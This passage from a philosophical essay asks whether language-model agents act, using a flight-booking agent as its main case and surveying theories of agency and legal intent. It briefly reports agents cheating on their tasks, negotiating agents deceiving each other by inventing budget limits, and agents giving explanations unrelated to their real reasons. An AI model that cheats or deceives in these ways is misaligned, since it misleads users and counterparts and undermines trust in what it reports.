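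The disposition to reach the museum may belong to Otto and the streets of Manhattan together, but only Otto walks there. If so, what acts and what is intelligent may not be the same thing, and we cannot infer from a system's intelligence that the whole system acts.

### A program that sorts X-rays

All these proposals are easiest to apply to things that move about, and harder to apply to a program that only classifies, such as one that labels chest X-rays "clear" or "suspicious". In Legg and Hutter's framework we can call the label an action, the image an observation and a correct label a reward. The label doesn't have to affect the patient's lungs, just as a guess doesn't have to affect the coins.

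*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) instead defines an agent's actions as the ways it can affect the environment and the people in it. Grasping an object is a physical action, and telling someone the price of a share is an informative one, because it changes what the person knows. Making a decision is not an action, since it changes only the agent's internal state. So the X-ray program acts only when it gives a doctor the result, not while its labels stay in its memory.

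This rule is sensible for designers who want to protect people from a machine's mistakes, because a label that nobody receives cannot mislead anyone. It is less convincing as a general account of action, since mental arithmetic is an action even when the person tells no one the answer. Communication is also not enough to make something an action. A mercury thermometer changes what a nurse knows about a patient's temperature, but it responds to heat as passively as a stone warming in the sun. Serafini and colleagues would not call the thermometer an agent, but that means they would exclude it for not being an agent, even though it communicates.

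Butlin would object instead, as he did to AlexNet, that the X-ray program's answers don't affect the input it receives next. Connecting a screen to the program would satisfy Serafini and colleagues but not Butlin. To satisfy him, the program might have to choose which scan to request next and learn from the result.

A silent classifier is also a problem for the idea, proposed in *Living Together*, that intelligence is primarily a property of actions. The paper also describes a "locked-in" intelligence that can make predictions and settle on a course of action but cannot communicate with anyone. If it performs no actions, there seems to be nothing for its intelligence to be a property of. The paper suggests a possible answer by also using "an intelligence" to mean an entity *capable* of goal-driven actions. Legg and Hutter likewise allow that something might be intelligent without using its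 intelligence to affect anything, but say that we could not observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence.

Some strokes can leave a patient locked in, fully awake but almost completely paralysed. Coelho Mollo accepts that his behavioural test fails for someone permanently unable to behave, and that we then have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the person still has the relevant dispositions. Paralysis does not make a patient less intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist in the actions someone is performing now, though it could still consist in an ability to act.

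Serafini and colleagues' rule therefore has an odd consequence for the X-ray program. Suppose the screen in the doctor's office is unplugged all morning and plugged in at noon. The program classifies images the same way all day, but under the rule it acts only in the afternoon. A doctor who studied the same images all morning without sharing her conclusions would still have been reading X-rays.

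## Language-model agents as a test case

A language-model agent can book a flight, reserving a seat and spending the traveller's money, whereas a program that labels X-rays leaves it to the doctor to act on the labels.

### How the program books a flight

The traveller asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday. The program she uses has two main parts. The language model takes in a text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Ordinary software repeatedly picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The developers have also put a list of tools into the text, such as a fare search and a payment service, with instructions for requesting them.

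The booking might go like this:

1. The traveller types her request, and the software adds it to the text.
2. The model generates a line that requests the fare search and gives Lisbon and Friday's date. Engineers call such a line a tool call.
3. The software recognises the tool call, runs the search and adds the results to the text. There is a direct flight for 140 euros and one through Madrid for 90.
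4. The model runs on the longer text and generates a comparison of the two flights, followed by a tool call that reserves the cheaper one.
5. The airline's computer replies that the last seat at 90 euros has gone. The software adds this reply to the text.
6. The model generates a new tool call, for a later flight through Madrid at 95 euros, and this time the reservation succeeds.
7. The model generates a tool call for the payment, and the software sends the traveller's card details to the airline.
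8. The airline confirms the booking, and the model generates a message that tells the traveller what she has bought.

Some programs pause before step 7 until the traveller approves the payment. Chai and Railton describe a similar agent that buys a cinema ticket. It may look up showings and reviews and take account of the user's tastes, although nobody told it to.

Typing the request is clearly an action by the traveller. It is harder to say which later event is the booking. The tool call in step 7 resembles a signature on a contract, but it is only text until the software executes it. Sending the card details changes the world, but the software would send them in the same way for a different flight. If the program acts at all, its action is probably the whole sequence from the first search to the payment, just as writing a letter includes all the pen strokes and not only one of them.

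Step 5 helps to show which system would be performing that action, because something has to respond to the loss of the seat. The software alone only passes on the airline's reply, and the model processes only the text that the software gives it. The traveller is away making coffee. Finding the later flight takes both the model and the software, so together they are the best candidate for an agent here. Similarly, we say that a woman signed a contract, not that her brain or her hand did.

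The model in this combined system may be serving thousands of other travellers at the same time. Only the text, which holds the request, the results and the choices so far, is specific to this booking. If someone deleted it after step 3, nothing in the system would still be directed at Lisbon. The agent, if there is one, may therefore exist only from the request to the confirmation. That is strange, but a short existence need not prevent it from acting, just as a mayfly's short life does not prevent it from flying.

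Whether or not the program acted, the traveller can still say that she booked the flight, just as Caesar could say that he built a bridge.

### Looking inside and watching from outside

Wong distinguishes two approaches to deciding whether a system is an agent. An architectural approach starts with clear cases of agents, asks how they are organised inside, and looks for the same organisation elsewhere, roughly as a physiologist would. This approach includes very different theories. Davidson looks for a capacity to reason, Burge for central control of the body, and Barandiaran and colleagues for an organisation that keeps itself going. A behavioural approach relies only on watching the system and interacting with it, much as a field biologist would study an unknown species.

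Dennett's intentional stance is one behavioural approach. Another is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people who converse with it through a terminal cannot tell it from a human being. Turing meant this as a test of thinking, but Wong also treats it as a test of agency, since thinking is ordinarily something one does.

Architectural approaches risk wrongly excluding agents with unfamiliar designs, while behavioural approaches make it too easy to count as an agent. The Turing test also wrongly excludes some agents, since a bat acts but could not hold a conversation.

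An airline's computer receives a name, a date and a card number, and often cannot detect whether a person or a program entered them. Booking a flight online is therefore a very easy Turing test. Even a simple script that buys the same ticket every Friday would pass, so passing is hardly any evidence about what made the booking.

Wong applied both approaches to ChatGPT as it was in 2024, asking whether it was more like a personal assistant, who does things, or a thesaurus, which people use to do things. Its behaviour was impressive, and in one experiment people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. Its architecture also gave some support to the comparison with an assistant. Developers had trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which on Butlin's theory can give a system goals, and the human feedback in that training was a little like the teaching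 of children.

Researchers still hesitated to call ChatGPT an agent, and Wong offers an explanation. In people and animals, general abilities depend on more specific ones. For example, someone who can talk sensibly about many subjects can usually also spot a simple pattern. ChatGPT conversed well but had trouble with visual puzzles designed to test abstraction and reasoning, so it was unclear which specific abilities its conversation depended on. Wong concludes that we need evidence of both general and specific abilities, and a more detailed account of which specific abilities the general ones depend on.

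This explains the hesitation but does little to justify it. Dogs act even though they cannot solve visual puzzles either. The uneven results were a reason to doubt that ChatGPT reasoned as people do, but they would count against its being an agent only if the case for its agency depended on its reasoning.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Language-model agents have improved a great deal since then. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

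Competence is harder to fake in a freelance project than in a conversation, because the project has to produce work that a client could use. It also requires many specific abilities at once. The new score therefore weakens the suspicion that these systems only talk well, although Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

It is much less clear that the score, or an improvement in it, bears on whether the systems act. Wong notes that researchers call some tests "agency benchmarks" because the tasks would involve agency if people did them, but doubts that such tests give any independent reason to think a language model is an agent.

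A failed attempt can still be an action. A clumsy carpenter whose shelf falls down has still put up a shelf. Likewise, if agents were acting in the projects they completed in 2025, they were presumably also acting in most of the projects they failed to complete, so an increase from one success in forty to about two in five is an increase in skill. Skill can still be indirect evidence of action, because an agent that finishes a long project must usually have noticed and corrected mistakes along the way, which matters on some accounts of action.

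### Degrees and dimensions of agency

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask simply whether a machine is an agent. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the two usual notions of agency fail to distinguish one AI system from another. Davidson's narrow notion requires intentions, beliefs and desires that arise within the system, and Longin thought no AI system had these. He thought every AI system met the broad notion, the minimal agency of Barandiaran and colleagues, because each is distinct from its surroundings, uses computing power to affect them, and has a programmed goal, such as making fewer errors.

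The argument about the broad notion is weak. Barandiaran and colleagues require a norm that comes from what the system needs to survive, and Longin himself describes the norm as one the system generates. A programmed goal does not obviously meet that condition. Their notion excludes most AI systems unless one loosens it.

Longin proposed a scale that adds levels between the broad notion and the narrow one. He based one of them on work by Butterfill and Ian Apperly about how young children keep track of what other people believe without fully understanding belief. A system at this level can link a movement to its likely goal, register where an object was last encountered, and predict the behavior of someone who has not noticed that the object has moved. Few systems in 2020 could do any of this.

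A present-day booking program might reach this level of the scale. Suppose the traveller asks for "the 90-euro flight I saw last night", and the price has since gone up. A program that replies that the fare has changed since she looked has kept track of what she last saw. But it is hard to see why this should make the booking more of an action. A spider crossing a table probably doesn't keep track of what anyone else sees, yet walking is still something it does. This level seems to measure social understanding.

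Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single scale. He gives each system a profile along five dimensions, so that one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. The booking program's profile would look roughly like this:

- Goal-directedness. A system has this in a minimal form if it aims for certain states in many situations and it helps us to predict the system if we attribute those goals to it. The booking program qualifies. A higher level requires the system to work out what each option would lead to and how good that would be, instead of repeating what has worked before.
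- Autonomy. This begins with being able to start behaving without an outsider's prompting, which ChatGPT could not do. The booking program waits for a request too, but a version that watches fares for a month starts each day's search by itself.
- Efficacy. A system has this if its behaviour affects the world without someone else's help. A language model that only produces text has none. The booking program has some, and more if the traveller does not have to approve the payment.
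- Planning. This depends on how far ahead a system can make decisions that depend on one another. It must also have learned that some steps are useful only for the sake of later ones, as reserving a seat is useful because one can then pay for it.
- Intentionality, which here means acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. He does not require consciousness, though he grants that this is controversial. The booking program can produce a reason for choosing Madrid and change its choice when the traveller objects, but whether the reason it produces is the one it acted on is another matter.

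The same language model gets a different profile when developers connect it to a payment service, although nothing inside the model changes. This is awkward for the view that agency belongs to the model alone, but less so if the candidate for agency is the model together with its software.

A profile is also more informative than a yes or no. For example, it can show that a paralysed patient who can communicate only with her eyes has very little efficacy but ranks high on every other dimension. However, it does not show whether a given movement is an action, because raising an arm is just as much an action for someone who can barely plan ahead as for a skilled planner.

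Chai and Railton also describe agency in several dimensions, but put more weight on how its parts fit together. They list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A motion-sensing light switch has hardly any agency, because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has a little more, since it swims towards the light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef.

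In their view, these capacities form a kind because together they allow a system to pursue a goal over time as circumstances change, which none of them achieves separately. A language model without tools does little of this. They describe it as a statistical model of language that produces output only when prompted. With tools, it can find out what it needs to know, make a plan, carry it out and check the result. This is a reason to regard the model and its software as one system, since the capacities work together only in the combined system.

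The booking program is weakest at learning. For Chai and Railton, an agent learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened. The program does this during a booking, when the airline's reply leads it to choose another flight. But unless the software saves a note, the program retains none of this afterwards and may start the next traveller's booking with the same mistake. Chai and Railton mention newer methods that let a model keep adjusting during use, so this limit may be temporary.

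### Action without a human model

Striano thinks philosophers have built too many human assumptions into the idea of action, and he tries to define it without will or awareness. He draws on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon and on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that Wiener helped to found. He defines action as purposeful behaviour that solves problems of compatibility by transmitting information, and so brings about a "metastable" equilibrium, one that lasts only until something new disturbs it.

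The booking fits this abstract definition fairly well. The traveller wants to leave on Friday and pay little, the airline has certain seats at certain prices, and the exchange of messages ends when one of those seats matches what the traveller wants. If the airline later cancels the flight, this balance is lost and the work starts again.

Striano calls something automatic if it only carries out what others have laid down in advance, and autonomous, or "reflexive", the word he prefers, if it can change what it does in the light of earlier results. People do many things automatically, and some machines are reflexive, so the distinction does not divide people from machines.

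This usefully corrects the idea that only machines are mechanical, but the definition is too broad. Striano says he wants to secure agency for any artificial entity. Even shivering seems to fit the definition, so it doesn't distinguish what a person does from what happens in her body. Removing human assumptions from the theory of action makes sense only if the theory keeps that distinction.

### Agency as something other people grant

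Timaite and Castelle argue that all these accounts are wrong to locate agency in the system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they say agency is a status people give to one another, and occasionally to other things, when they hold them to account.

Timaite and Castelle adopt an analysis that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling what one does, designing it to achieve something, and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame what one does, and that one may have a right or a duty to do it. They compared six definitions of an agent from AI and robotics research in the 1990s. All six included control and design. Only Castelfranchi's 1994 definition included foreseeing how others will react, and only his had any element of accountability, since it allowed for obligations between agents.

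To find out whether present-day AI agents have the missing side, Timaite and Castelle suggest asking the people who use them. Would the traveller blame the program for a missed connection in Madrid? She might shout at it, but Timaite and Castelle think this would be pointless if the model cannot learn from her anger. Could the program answer for its choice? It can easily generate an explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with what led to the choice. Would she give it a present and expect one in return? They think the absurdity of such questions shows how little agency these programs have.

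They also suspect a motive behind the word's popularity. If a program is considered an agent, the company that sells it can blame the program when something goes wrong. This is a good reason to be careful about calling programs agents, but it doesn't show that they aren't agents, since a clerk still acts even when a manager can shift blame onto him.

The main difficulty is that we usually hold someone to account after deciding that she did something. When a waiter drops a tray, we want to know whether he let go or someone pushed him before we blame him. If blame made him an agent, that question would have no point. Spiders and babies also seem to act, although nobody holds them to account. Timaite and Castelle may be describing what it takes to be a responsible member of a society, which requires much more than acting.

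### Six marks applied to one booking

Booking the flight to Lisbon counts as an action under some of the criteria that philosophers and engineers have proposed, but not under others. The table treats the booking as something the model and its software do together, without the traveller approving each step.

| Mark | Does the booking have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Arguably | The program settles on a flight and fits its later steps to that choice, but it is disputed whether it has beliefs and desires |
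| Awareness | Probably not | There is little reason to think that current AI agents have experiences |
| Guidance | Yes | When the cheap seat goes, the program finds another way to get the traveller to Lisbon |
| Feedback | Yes | The software returns every result to the model, and a gap between the result and the request changes the next step |
| Ownership of the goal | Doubtful | The trip is the traveller's goal, and the program loses nothing if she stays at home |
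| Interpretability | Yes | "It is after a cheap flight on Friday" predicts its steps, including the ones after a setback |

Some of these verdicts are easy to test. If the airline's website lists the cheapest flight first, a program that always takes the first result will appear to have the goal of saving money. If the program still chooses the cheapest flight when the list is reversed, it is responding to the price, and that goal explains its behavior better than the rule of taking the first result.

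A booking can also look the same without being guided. A script that replays recorded clicks might buy the same ticket if nothing goes wrong, but it would keep clicking even if the seat were no longer available.

By the standard of self-maintenance, the program has no goal of its own, but by Butlin's standard, reinforcement learning may have given it one. That goal might be to complete whatever task a user sets, whereas the traveller's goal is to fly to Lisbon. Cheating by such agents suggests that such a goal can differ from what anyone wanted.

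### How the law treats the booking

A court has to decide whether the traveller must pay for the ticket even if these questions remain unsettled. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that it can, because the law uses intent to decide which promises bind people and who is responsible for harm, and has never treated it as simply a description of what goes on in someone's mind.

In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he meant it. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

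Two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, recognise contracts formed by "electronic agents" even if no human reviews them at the time. The intent comes from the decision to use the program for such transactions. On this approach, the traveller would normally have to pay for the 95-euro flight, although she never saw it, because she authorised that kind of purchase. If the program had also booked a hotel, whether she had to pay for it would depend on whether her request covered hotels or she had given the hotel good reason to think it did.

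Gervais and Nay separate this question of attribution from the question of status, which asks whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties. They think that courts should sometimes treat its conduct as intentional while refusing it that status. They propose five factors for deciding when:

- how much the system does on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles;
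- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard it is to explain its behaviour;
- how risky the setting is.

The answer may differ between areas of law. The same conduct might count as intentional in a suit for damages but not in a criminal trial.

They support the second factor with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build working server software while the researchers' set-up introduced one failure after another, such as missing components and corrupted files. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective and rarely just repeated a failed command. In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred software licences. They regularly misled each other, for example by inventing limits on their budgets, although nobody had told them to.

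The first result does not set the agent apart from a thermostat, which also never switches to a different objective. Unlike a thermostat, the agent changed its methods, in some trials even switching to another programming language. Gervais and Nay also report that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, built, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering, so it would be good for other people to repeat them.

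Gervais and Nay reach nearly the opposite conclusion about responsibility from Striano, who holds that no individual can be fully accountable for what an autonomous program does, because people can neither control nor predict it. They reply, in effect, that employers cannot fully predict their employees either. The more freedom someone gives an agent, the more risk she takes for how the agent uses it. This seems fairer to the airline, which had no say in which program the traveller used.

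They reject legal personhood for a related reason. Nobody can meaningfully punish or shame a program, and any money it owed would have to come from the people behind it, so making it a person might only help those people avoid blame. They compare programs to animals under the law. If a dog bites a visitor and its owner knew it was dangerous, the owner has to pay, and the court does not ask what the dog intended.

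The law therefore classifies cases differently from any theory of action. A dog acts, but the law still holds its owner responsible. The rules on electronic agents also apply to simple programs that follow fixed instructions, such as the script that buys the same ticket every Friday. The script's owner would owe the airline the fare, just as the traveller does.
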